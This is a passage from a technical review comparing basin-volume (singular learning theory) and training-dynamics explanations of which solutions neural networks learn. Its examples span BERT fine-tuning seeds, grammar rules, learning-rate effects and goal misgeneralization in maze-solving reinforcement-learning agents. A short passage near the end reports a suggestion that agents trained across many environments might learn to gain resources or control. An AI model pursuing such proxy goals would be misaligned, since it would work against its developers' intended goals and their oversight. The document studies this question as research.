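Other explanations of the same pattern do not rely on basin volume. Carroll and colleagues summarize two from 2024, both for classification. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, the network learns to use its context faster than it memorizes labels, but a penalty on the context-reading mechanism can later make the network rely on memorized labels instead. Bryan Chan and colleagues argue that using the context is at first more accurate for rare classes, but that memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of a class. Singh and colleagues' *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a mixture of competition and cooperation between strategies.

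A hypothetical example shows that a difference in speed is enough to make a strategy temporary. A network's output is g times the generalizing prediction plus m times the memorizing one, and both g and m start at zero. On the training tasks, the memorizing prediction is exactly right. The two predictions have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and m has one-hundredth the learning rate of g. Gradient descent in very small steps on half the squared error then gives these values:

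| Training time | g (generalizing) | m (memorizing) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The network relies on the generalizing prediction early on because g can grow quickly and removes most of the error. It then slowly replaces this prediction with the more accurate one. But the loss has a single minimum, at g = 0 and m = 1, where λ = 1. On a fixed dataset large enough to determine g and m, the posterior stays close to this minimum throughout training, even while the network switches from one prediction to the other.

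### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which pairs each sudden transition in training with a switch of the posterior between the same two solutions. The paper tests it on the network that arranges features as polygons, which compresses six features into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth feature, while the hexagon includes all six.

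The researchers first sampled the posterior for datasets of different sizes. The posterior switched from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The earlier estimate of 445 leaves out the prior, which disfavors the hexagon because its weights are larger. Adding a term for the prior to the formula moves the predicted switch to 601.

They then trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near high-loss arrangements to make transitions easier to observe. The loss fell in steps. Each plateau matched a known arrangement, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. The hypothesis requires this pattern because, to leading order, a solution with lower loss and higher λ overtakes its predecessor at some sample size. A transition that lowered both would generally have no corresponding switch. Most of the observed transitions appeared to have one, but two were inconclusive because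 the predicted switch came at a sample size too small for the formula to be reliable.

The dataset had 1,000 examples throughout each run, so the posterior never changed while SGD moved from one arrangement to the next. The hypothesis matches the pair of solutions in each transition, but it does not predict when in training the transition will happen.

The final arrangements also differ from those the posterior favors. At 1,000 examples, the formula with the prior term favors the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, but none of the SGD transitions listed in the paper ends in the hexagon. The researchers note that a move to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given step, for instance because a high-loss barrier separates the two regions.

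Some runs moved from the pentagon to its variant with the higher λ. Under the formula, that variant has a higher posterior probability than the pentagon only above about 1,600 examples, and at 1,000 the pentagon is about 30 times more probable. By this calculation, SGD moved to a solution with lower loss but also lower posterior probability. The hypothesis still holds for this transition, because it requires only that the posterior switch from the pentagon to the variant at some sample size.

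### Opposing staircases in deep linear networks

Levine proposes studying the link between SGD and Bayesian learning in deep linear networks, where both can be described explicitly. These networks multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear step. When the weights start small, such a network learns one feature at a time, as in the two-matrix case above, so its loss falls in steps. With two features of strengths 1 and 0.5, the total squared error falls from 1.25 to 0.25 and then to 0. In the open problem "Opposing staircases", Levine asks whether a Bayesian measure of complexity rises in steps as the loss falls.

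Each plateau before the last lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The LLC is not properly defined at such a point. The simplest example is a network with one weight in each of two layers, a and b, and a loss of ½(1 − ab)². At a = b = 0, the loss is ½ and the gradient is zero. The loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. Half of the nearby settings therefore have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of settings with a loss below ½ + ε does not shrink to zero as ε does, and it scales with an exponent of 0.

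Levine suggests, as one candidate, a two-sided exponent that counts only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. In the two-weight network, these are roughly the settings where ab is between −ε and ε. Their area is of order ε·log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = 1, the loss is within ε when ab is within √(2ε) of 1, which gives an exponent of 1/2. So in this network the exponent goes down as the loss goes down, which is the opposite of the proposed pattern.

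The two-weight network has only one feature to learn, so it cannot settle the question for a longer staircase. At any saddle, the two-sided exponent is never above 1, because the settings with exactly the saddle's loss form a boundary between better and worse settings. This boundary has only one dimension fewer than weight space, so the volume close to it shrinks no faster than ε. The LLC at a minimum of a large network can be far higher than 1, which makes the two numbers hard to compare.

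The same problem affects LLC curves measured during training. The usual estimator produces a number at any setting of the weights, but that number is an estimate of λ only at a local minimum. In the polygon experiments, the estimator gave negative values for some highly degenerate arrangements, although λ cannot be negative. The researchers argue that the ordering of the estimates was still correct.

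Deep linear networks also show that the timing of a step can depend on a feature's starting value, which is separate from the posterior. In the earlier example, a feature of strength 1 that started at 0.001 reached half strength after about 3.5 time units. If it had started at 0.000001, it would have taken about 6.9. Under a fixed prior, the starting value does not affect the sample size at which the posterior would add the feature.

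### Training steps and sample size

Every step in the transformer experiments used new sequences, so the switch to memorizing could have come from the growing number of examples or from slow learning. In either case, the switch would take longer with more tasks. The temporary use of ridge regression therefore fits the degeneracy account but does not favor it over the dynamics account.

The learning rate also makes the timing of the turns toward memorizing harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues raised it steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and the turns for 16 to 128 tasks all began in that period. Between the turns for 16 and 128 tasks, the number of examples grew 5.7-fold, but the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far grew about 33-fold. That sum is only a rough guide to how far the weights can move, because the Adam optimizer also rescales each step. Still, the timing could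 depend on either quantity, and we can't tell which from runs with a single schedule.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate during training made networks more closely follow the predicted path to memorizing, though the effect seemed to fade later in training. The learning rate schedule does not change the number of examples or the loss of each strategy, so its effect is direct evidence that training dynamics influence when the strategy changes.

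Networks trained on many tasks pose a different problem for the degeneracy account. Memorizing has a lower loss for any finite number of tasks, so the formula implies that networks must eventually memorize. But in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, networks above the threshold kept using ridge regression until training ended. The network may have been too small to memorize so many tasks, or training may have been too short. The collapse of internal weights may also have made further change difficult, or SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion. Wurgaft and colleagues detected a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks, which supports the explanation that training was too short.

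All of these switches to memorizing involve a difference in loss, but a proxy goal and the intended goal may have the same loss. If "move right" and "reach the coin" earn the same reward in every training level, more examples only shift the posterior further toward the goal with the lower λ, at least to leading order. Degeneracy therefore would not easily explain a late switch to a goal with equal reward and a higher λ, but slow learning along a nearly flat direction could. A late switch to a lower λ at equal loss occurs in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training data and much later finds a simpler solution that generalizes. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff does not explain this, although the smaller terms in the free energy might.

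## Effects of seed, data order and learning rate

Researchers can also hold the data and architecture fixed and change a training setting such as the seed, the order of the examples or the learning rate. They then test the trained networks on a diagnostic set, which contains situations where following a particular shortcut gives wrong answers.

### One language model fine-tuned 100 times

An early experiment of this kind used BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, or trained it further on a narrower task, in 100 separate runs. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, using a standard dataset called MNLI. Every run started from the same BERT weights, and the runs differed only in the data order and the starting weights of a small classifier added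 on top.

The diagnostic set, HANS, tests for several shortcuts. One is lexical overlap, which means accepting the second sentence whenever all its words appear in the first. A model that does this would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

On ordinary held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 5% and 55%. On pairs that only swap subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66.2%.

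Small differences between seeds can come from the limited size of a test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the standard BERT model on another task. It estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. A 50-point range on HANS is far too large to explain this way.

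### Loss barriers between the models

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima that attract training equally. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such a structure by measuring the loss on the straight line between each pair of the 100 models. If the two models have weights θ_A and θ_B, the networks on this line have weights

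θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

with α between 0 and 1. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss doesn't rise along the line. Studies of image classifiers had found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are usually connected in this way.

The height of a barrier is how far the loss along a path rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at its two ends. Juneja and colleagues used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the path. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, dips to 0.3, rises to 0.45 halfway, dips to 0.3 again and ends at 0.5. The path has no barrier between its two ends, but it has one of 0.15 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

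The researchers then grouped the models by their convexity gaps, using the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, and found one cluster of 88 models and another of 12. The large cluster averaged 30.1% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, and the small one averaged 9.6%. Models in the small cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the large cluster took account of syntax but tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that the first sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it. Such a model would conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

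Connectivity and HANS score probably don't sort the models into quite the same groups, although *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two groupings as essentially equivalent. None of the 12 models scored above about 16%, but if the scores in the large cluster were roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of its models would also fall below that level. The large cluster's average is well under 50%, so many of its models still relied on lexical overlap.

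The researchers repeated the analysis on two other tasks. For 100 models that judged whether two questions were paraphrases, the clusters differed only slightly on the diagnostic set (average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of 0.436 and 0.424) but more clearly on held-out data. Models near the boundary could drift toward the larger cluster later in training, but those near the center of either cluster moved further in, so the small cluster was not just an early stage that every run would leave.

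In the other task, judging whether sentences were grammatical, only the data order varied. One of 48 models ended up separate from the rest, and it did better than the others on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. This suggests that data order alone can change the outcome, although a single model is weak evidence. Random shuffling is also a weak test of order, because each run sees the same mixture of examples throughout training, unlike a run that trains an agent on one goal before another.

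The clusters mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training only the classifier is a convex problem, so each run should begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. The result fits the dynamics account, in which the classifier's random starting weights help determine the final cluster. But the extra stage also changes the gradients that BERT receives early in fine-tuning. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters even without this stage.

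Two more results bear on the degeneracy account. Sharpness, a measure of how quickly the loss rises around a model, was a poor predictor of the model's HANS score. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two clusters along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The clusters are therefore separate basins only if models in the same basin must be connected by straight low-loss paths. If any connected low-loss region counts as a basin, the clusters share one, and comparing the volumes of whole basins cannot predict which behavior a run will show.

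The models along these curved paths did poorly on the lexical overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues infer that gradient descent finds the better models even though the surrounding low-loss region contains many models that use the shortcut. That would count against the volume hypothesis, but a few paths are a tiny and possibly unrepresentative sample of the region.

### Grammar rules that differ between seeds

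In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) compared two rules that fit the training data equally well. HANS does not make this comparison, because MNLI is a natural dataset that nobody designed to be ambiguous. Small transformers learned an artificial task, turning statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

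Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the correct question, and every question in training was compatible with both. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the hierarchical rule moves "does" and the linear rule moves "doesn't". A network that follows the hierarchical rule therefore scores 100% on the off-distribution test, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

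The training data also included statements that the network only had to copy. Some were center-embedded, meaning that a clause separated the subject from its verb, such as "that doesn't sing" after "the unicorn". Without center-embedded sentences, the network didn't learn the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 seeds. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the networks strongly favored the hierarchical rule. Held-out accuracy was 100% in both cases.

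When the training data mixed sentence types, the outcome depended on the seed. Qin and colleagues tested the networks every 2,000 steps and found that some runs swung between high and low off-distribution accuracy. The stable runs all ended at either 100% or 0%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the data favored the hierarchical rule, some seeds scored 0% and others 80–100%. The average score was about 80%, which implies that at least four in five seeds had mostly learned the hierarchical rule. Some seeds still learned the linear rule when all the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule.

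Results also depended on the number of layers. With 90% hierarchy-favoring data, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer networks still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

A similar split appeared in a counting task, where networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60. The table gives the proportions for several of these experiments.

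| Task | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, BERT | 100 | 88 in the syntax-aware cluster, 12 in the other |
| Grammatical acceptability, BERT, only data order varied | 48 | 47 in one cluster, 1 outside it |
| Question formation, no center-embedded sentences | 50 | None learned the hierarchical rule |
| Question formation, 10% hierarchy-favoring data | 80 | At least 80% hierarchical, the rest linear |
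| Counting beyond the training length, two layers | 250 | About 75% succeeded, 25% failed |

Most of these experiments changed the initialization and the data order together. Dodge and colleagues varied them separately in 2020 when fine-tuning language models and, according to the summary by Zhao and colleagues, found that both contributed equally to the variation in performance.

Differences between seeds can be visible inside a network before anyone tests it on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on tasks that several rules could solve. They examined each network's attention patterns, which show what parts of the input it draws on. The patterns on ordinary inputs predicted which rule the network would follow on unfamiliar ones. But some patterns suppressed the rule they predicted,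 so a pattern can predict a behavior without causing it.

### Comparing the split with volume shares

As with the coin agent, results across seeds are not enough to show which of the two accounts is right. If syntax-aware solutions held 88% of the posterior and the others 12%, random sampling would give the same proportions as the BERT runs. The frequencies are evidence against the volume account only if they differ from the volume shares by more than chance would explain. With 12 of 100 runs in the small cluster, any volume share between about 7% and 20% for that cluster would be compatible with the result.

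Nobody has measured those shares, and measuring them accurately enough would be hard. A ratio of 88 to 12 is less than one order of magnitude, but the volume that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for a small language model was hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude below 1. A tiny relative error in the exponent of either volume would therefore change the estimated ratio by many orders of magnitude.

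Measuring basin volume in fine-tuning also requires choosing a prior. Every run started from the same BERT weights, so only the classifier's initialization varied. Under that initialization distribution, any region that requires different BERT weights has zero volume. A defender of the degeneracy account could instead use a prior spread around the pretrained weights, but the choice of width could change each region's share of the volume.

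Another, indirect argument against the posterior as an explanation for these splits is that it should rarely be so evenly divided when there are many examples. The small BERT cluster had slightly lower held-out accuracy (83.9% against 84.4%). If its average training loss were also higher by 0.01, then with 100,000 examples the difference in fit would multiply the posterior odds against it by e^1000. Its λ would have to be lower by about 87 to cancel this, which is possible but would be a coincidence.

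The split between rules also persists across grammar datasets, which is hard to explain if SGD samples from a posterior. With 50,000 copied statements, as in Qin and colleagues' mixtures, raising the share of center-embedded sentences from 10% to 100% replaces 45,000 of them. If each replacement favored the hierarchical solution by only 0.001 in log-probability, the posterior odds would change by a factor of more than 10^19. We would then expect a split at one mixture to become near-unanimity at the other, but Zhao and colleagues found both rules at each. The argument is weaker if SGD samples at a high temperature, which reduces the effect of differences in fit, or if both solutions fit the copied statements equally well.

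*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) uses a Bayesian analysis to argue that transformers favor the hierarchical rule because it is simpler. Qin and colleagues make a related objection, that the analysis doesn't explain why runs differ or why the hierarchical rule appears late. A posterior divided between the rules could explain the differences, but the delay is harder to explain. On the original question dataset, every run scored 0% off-distribution after its training loss had converged, and some runs began to succeed only later. The dataset was fixed, so the posterior hadn't changed, and a defender of the analysis would have to say that the runs had not yet had time to sample it.

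The unstable runs provide a way to test that reply. If a run has settled into sampling from the posterior, the fraction of time it spends following each rule should match the fraction of seeds following that rule at any one moment. A run that stays at 0% while most other seeds stay at 100% is not yet sampling both rules, even if its training loss is flat.

### How large steps can change the solution

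Gradient noise can make solutions sparser, meaning that fewer units are active or contribute to the output. A hidden unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b contributes in proportion to ab, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. The noise therefore shrinks as both weights approach zero, and a unit that drifts there tends to stay. A higher learning rate amplifies the noise and speeds up the drift. However, as with Larsson's drift toward degenerate solutions, we can't use this effect to predict which of two competing cues will survive.

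Large steps can affect that choice even without noise, because of the 2/η stability limit on curvature. In the earlier example, two cues always agree in training, and the first has twice the scale of the second. If each cue has two weights that are multiplied together, the network's output is 2a₁b₁z₁ + a₂b₂z₂. The loss is half the squared error.

The curvature at the minimum is at least 4 if the network relies only on the first cue, but can be as low as 2 if it relies only on the second. With very small steps and all weights starting at 0.01, the first cue grows faster and ends up supplying more than 99% of the output. With a learning rate of 0.8, training can settle only where the curvature is no higher than 2.5, which requires the second cue to supply at least 75% of the output. A network that converged at this rate would follow the second cue whenever the two disagreed.

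The LLC is 1/2 at all these solutions, so it does not predict that the behavior will change with the learning rate. The effect also depends on the architecture. In the earlier version, with one weight per cue, every solution has the same curvature, so changing the learning rate cannot favor one solution over another in this way.

### Learning rate and spurious cues

Li, Wei and Ma reported in 2019 that large and small learning rates can lead a network to learn qualitatively different features. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested whether the learning rate affects reliance on spurious cues, which predict the label during training but not at test time. In one of their datasets, each image contains two digits. The dimmer digit always gives the correct label, and the brighter one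 matches that label in 97.5% of training images.

The networks normally trained at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until they classified every training image correctly. A network could do this by learning the reliable cue, or by following the spurious one and memorizing the exceptions. Across several datasets and architectures, networks trained at higher learning rates were more accurate on test data where the spurious cue no longer helped. They also kept more of this accuracy after the researchers removed some of their units. The comparison excludes any learning rate at which a seed diverged or lost more than 25% in accuracy.

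Barsbey and colleagues attribute the result to what happens early in training. They argue that the network learns the simple spurious cue first at any learning rate. A large rate then makes the network's outputs grow quickly, which produces high-confidence errors on images where the cue predicts the wrong label.

Suppose a two-class network follows the spurious cue on every image, and the cue indicates the wrong class on 2.5% of them. These exceptions account for about 10% of the total cross-entropy loss if the network's log-odds for the class it chooses are 1, and about 95% if they are 5. In the second case, the gradient mostly acts to correct the network's mistakes, which pushes the network away from relying on the cue. With a small learning rate, this pressure is weaker, and the network can memorize the exceptions while still using the cue.

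To support this explanation, Barsbey and colleagues measured the largest share of the loss that came from exceptions at any time during training. This share correlated very strongly with accuracy on the unbiased test. The learning rate could affect both separately, so the correlation doesn't establish that one caused the other, and they describe their account as far from complete.

The mechanism requires exceptions, which a fully ambiguous training set doesn't have. In the coin agent's training levels, moving right is never a mistake, so a larger learning rate has nothing to amplify. Gradient starvation comes from the same property of the cross-entropy loss, but without exceptions, confidence only shrinks the gradient for learning another cue. The stability limit in the two-cue example could still matter, but these experiments don't test it separately.

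Barsbey and colleagues also compared large learning rates with changes to batch size, momentum, weight penalties and the loss function, and with a training method that searches for flat minima. Large learning rates did as well as or better than each alternative on robustness, compressibility and use of the reliable cue taken together. If flatness fully explained the effect of large learning rates, one might expect the flat-minima method to match it. Sharpness also predicted behavior poorly in the BERT experiments.

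On ordinary image datasets, networks trained at higher learning rates relied less on backgrounds, according to estimates of how much each pixel influenced their outputs. This evidence is indirect, so it is weaker than the tests with conflicting cues, where a network's output shows which cue it followed.

### Separating temperature from training dynamics

A supporter of the degeneracy account can describe any effect of the learning rate as sampling at a different temperature. In the sampling picture, doubling the learning rate doubles the temperature, which has the same effect as halving n in the free energy formula. In the earlier example with δλ = 10 and δL = 0.01, the better-fitting solution is favored by about 2,700 to 1 at 10,000 examples, but doubling the temperature would favor the more degenerate solution by about 2 × 10^15 to 1.

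Nobody has measured λ for the solutions in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, so this description is too flexible to test against their results. If the solution that uses the reliable cue is more degenerate, a higher temperature could favor it over one that memorizes the exceptions. But a solution that follows the spurious cue and gets the exceptions wrong might be more degenerate still. A high enough temperature would then favor that solution, the opposite of what the researchers found.

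The temperature reading makes a clearer prediction when two solutions have equal loss, because a higher temperature then weakens the preference for the more degenerate one. In the earlier example with δλ = 1/2, raising the temperature tenfold reduces the odds from 316:1 to 100:1. Temperature would therefore not explain a result in which a higher learning rate strengthened this preference at equal loss. In this formula, a higher learning rate favors the more degenerate solution only if that solution fits worse, with n·δL roughly greater than δλ.

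Changing the batch size provides another test. In the sampling picture, only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters, so multiplying both by four should leave the distribution of behaviors unchanged, even though the stability limit would fall to a quarter. An experimenter could also remove the batch noise by using the full dataset for every step. If the learning rate still changed the behavior, temperature could not be the reason. In both tests, the runs should cover the same total ηT, since a higher rate with the same number of steps also moves the weights further along nearly flat directions.

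If training acts like a sampler that has reached equilibrium, its outcome depends only on the current temperature, so runs that end at the same low learning rate should behave alike even if their peak rates differed. Barsbey and colleagues report that their results were qualitatively the same, and sometimes stronger, with schedules that lower the rate during training, including cosine annealing, which reduces it gradually toward a low final value. This suggests that a high rate early in training has a lasting effect, as the dynamics account predicts. One could still describe training as a sampler that cooled too quickly to reach equilibrium, but the outcome would then depend on the cooling schedule as well as on volume.

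## Goals learned by reinforcement-learning agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning gathers its own data, because its actions determine what it experiences next. The basin-volume and training-dynamics accounts both have to allow for this. A posterior needs a rule for weighing experience that earlier versions of the agent collected, and early learning can affect later behavior by changing what the agent sees. Studies of agents in small mazes have measured the LLC during training, varied the sequence of goals that an agent trains on, or varied only the random seed.

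### Cheese in the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. Finding the cheese is the intended goal, and going to the corner is a proxy goal. The researchers call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly on that level and still do badly at the intended goal.

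If returns lie between 0 and 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most α in average return. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, the loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return could end with this policy. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen, because it makes no assumptions about inductive bias.

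To help agents learn the intended goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training them on the levels where they currently fall furthest short of the best return. In their experiments, this made agents more likely to learn that goal, but it did not always work.

Elliott and colleagues simplified the task to an open 11 × 11 grid. The cheese lies in a random cell in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse starts in a random cell. If it reaches the cheese after T moves, it earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.98, reaching the cheese in 10 moves earns 0.83.

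The agent is a convolutional network that takes the whole grid as input. It learns with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each action more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. The mouse and cheese can occupy only 14,520 combinations of positions, so the researchers could calculate an agent's regret exactly at any point in training.

Agents typically passed through up to three stable policies:

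- **Drifting:** the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
- **Corner-seeking:** the mouse heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way.
- **Cheese-seeking:** the mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese.

The table gives the average LLC estimates for 25 agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The regrets are exact values for ideal versions of the three policies, not measurements from trained agents.

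| Policy | Regret | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.51 | 29.5 | 6.4 |
| Corner-seeking | 0.37 | 125.5 | 46.5 |
| Cheese-seeking | 0 | 328.3 | 84.7 |

### Regret falls as the LLC rises

Elliott and colleagues apply singular learning theory by using regret in place of loss. After n episodes, their posterior density at weights w is proportional to the prior density times exp(−nG_n(w)), where G_n(w) is the estimated regret of an agent with those weights.

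The estimate for an agent with weights w has to use episodes that other versions of the agent produced. Each episode therefore counts in proportion to the probability that the agent with weights w would produce it, divided by the probability that the version that did produce it would. If the agent with weights w is twice as likely as the earlier version to take each of an episode's three actions, the episode counts eight times as much.

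The free energy formula then keeps its form. The proof assumes that an optimal policy almost always obtains the optimal return, and the paper gives deterministic environments as an example.

The theorem describes the posterior, not the agents that SGD produces. Elliott and colleagues say nobody has formally described how the two are related, so they use the theory to make qualitative predictions: regret should fall in sudden steps separated by plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each step.

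The experiments confirmed both predictions. The total size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, so larger weights alone do not explain the steps in the LLC. The LLC fell gradually during the later part of the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking periods, although the policy hardly changed. The researchers interpret this decline as SGD finding simpler internal representations of the same policy.

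The estimates for the first two policies are harder to interpret because the LLC is properly defined only at a local minimum. In the leftmost column, a drifting mouse wastes half its moves walking into the wall. Shifting some probability from "left" to "up" there would lower its regret, so a small change in the weights can probably improve the policy. The same is true of a corner-seeking mouse whose cheese lies below it. The researchers chose their sampling settings partly to stop the sampler from improving the agent while it estimated the LLC.

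### When the policies change

Elliott and colleagues trained agents with about 25 seeds for each of 12 combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99). All the agents began drifting early. The number of training steps before they became corner-seeking was approximately

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

This fit explained 99.3% of the variance. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it gives about 990 steps.

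A higher discount rate delayed the change, and in some cases the corner-seeking period disappeared. With γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, agents went directly from drifting to cheese-seeking. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, agents skipped the corner-seeking period on some seeds but not others. A developer who stopped training partway could therefore get different goals from different seeds.

The timing of a switch allows a stricter test of the theory than the rising LLC does. According to Elliott and colleagues, the sets of weights that produce these policies are the same for all α and γ strictly between 0 and 1. If the LLCs also stay the same, the critical sample size for a switch depends only on the difference in regret.

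Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 at γ = 0.98 increases the regret difference between drifting and corner-seeking from 0.115 to 0.139. The formula therefore predicts that the switch will come roughly a fifth sooner, but in the fit it comes 16% later. Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 at α = 0.4 reduces the difference from 0.115 to 0.102. The formula predicts a delay of about 15%, but the fitted delay is 89%.

The predicted sample sizes are also much too small. With the mean LLC estimates in the table, the switch from drifting to corner-seeking should come after about 6,000 episodes, fewer than the 9,600 used in a single training step. The agents switched after roughly 9.5 million. If SGD samples at a high temperature, all the critical sizes would be larger, but the predicted effect of α would still have the wrong sign.

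The formula also places the switch from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking at about 4,600 episodes, before the agent would have become corner-seeking. To leading order, the posterior should therefore go straight from drifting to cheese-seeking. This result is fragile and would reverse if the mean LLC of the corner-seeking policy were 110 instead of 126.

The LLC's rises match the theory's qualitative prediction, but the timing of the first switch gives the theory little support. The dynamics account would also have to explain this timing, and Elliott and colleagues don't test an explanation based on learning speed.

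### A proxy goal with equal reward

Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as arguably a case of a simpler policy beating a better one. In one run they cite, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the mouse would have gone to the corner if training had stopped after 2,000 steps, although the designer might have wanted it to seek the cheese.

They suggest that an agent stopped early in training may be following a qualitatively different policy from the intended one. This contrasts with a common view that training refines and adds to earlier policies, which would make the early agent an unfinished version of the intended one. They extend the argument to agents trained in many environments, which might learn to gain resources or control because this is simpler than learning a separate strategy for each one. Their experiments don't test that extension.

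A developer would probably notice the problem in the 2,000-step agent, because an ideal corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese only 29% of the time when the cheese is in a random cell. The coin agent, however, earned full reward in training, so a developer could not have detected a problem from its reward.

The closest equivalent in the gridworld is α = 0, where the cheese is always in the corner during training. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking then both have zero regret, so the formula favors whichever has the lower λ. Elliott and colleagues, citing the earlier study by Abdel Sadek's group, say that agents trained this way learn to seek the corner.

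The table's LLC estimates can't show whether degeneracy explains that result. They are based on regret at α = 0.6, where weight changes that spoil the mouse's response to cheese outside the corner raise the cheese-seeking policy's regret. At α = 0, the same changes don't raise regret, so the policy's λ could be much lower.

The researchers estimated LLCs with α = 0, using agents trained at other values of α. The change from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking often appeared in these estimates as a spike or a change in slope, even though both policies have zero regret at α = 0. But the estimates varied much more, within and between seeds, than those made with the training value of α. The α = 0 estimates do not establish which policy is more degenerate when the two earn equal reward.

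### Goals that persist from earlier training

Elliott and colleagues kept the same mix of episodes throughout each run. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the goal partway through training for many of their agents. Each agent moved through 8 × 8 mazes, which it saw as color images. It received a reward of +1 for reaching an object with a particular color and shape, and −0.1 for each move that did not reach it.

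Each goal combined one of three colors (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Twelve agents each trained on one goal. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal, which was always red or black, giving another 96 agents. In at least one stage, a further 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that did not affect the reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

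Brown and Young tested what the 298 agents preferred by putting each one in mazes with two objects and recording which object it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a color or shape that had never been a goal, which gave 276 pairings. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pairing.

Training had not rewarded agents for choosing consistently among these objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. The researchers used the Elo system from chess to score each object for each agent. The difference between two objects' scores determines the odds that the agent chooses one over the other. If an agent chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at the same odds, it should choose A over C at 9 to 1.

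Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairings predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties. Therefore, 24 scores can summarize most of an agent's behavior across 276 pairings.

Overall, the agents' preferences followed shape more than color, but this depended on the training goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the color of the walls, had the least influence.

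Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. The second stage never penalized the old preference because the red cross was the only object in the maze, so the agent never encountered anything blue or diamond-shaped. The weights behind that preference may have persisted for the same reason that a weight on an always-zero pixel keeps its starting value.

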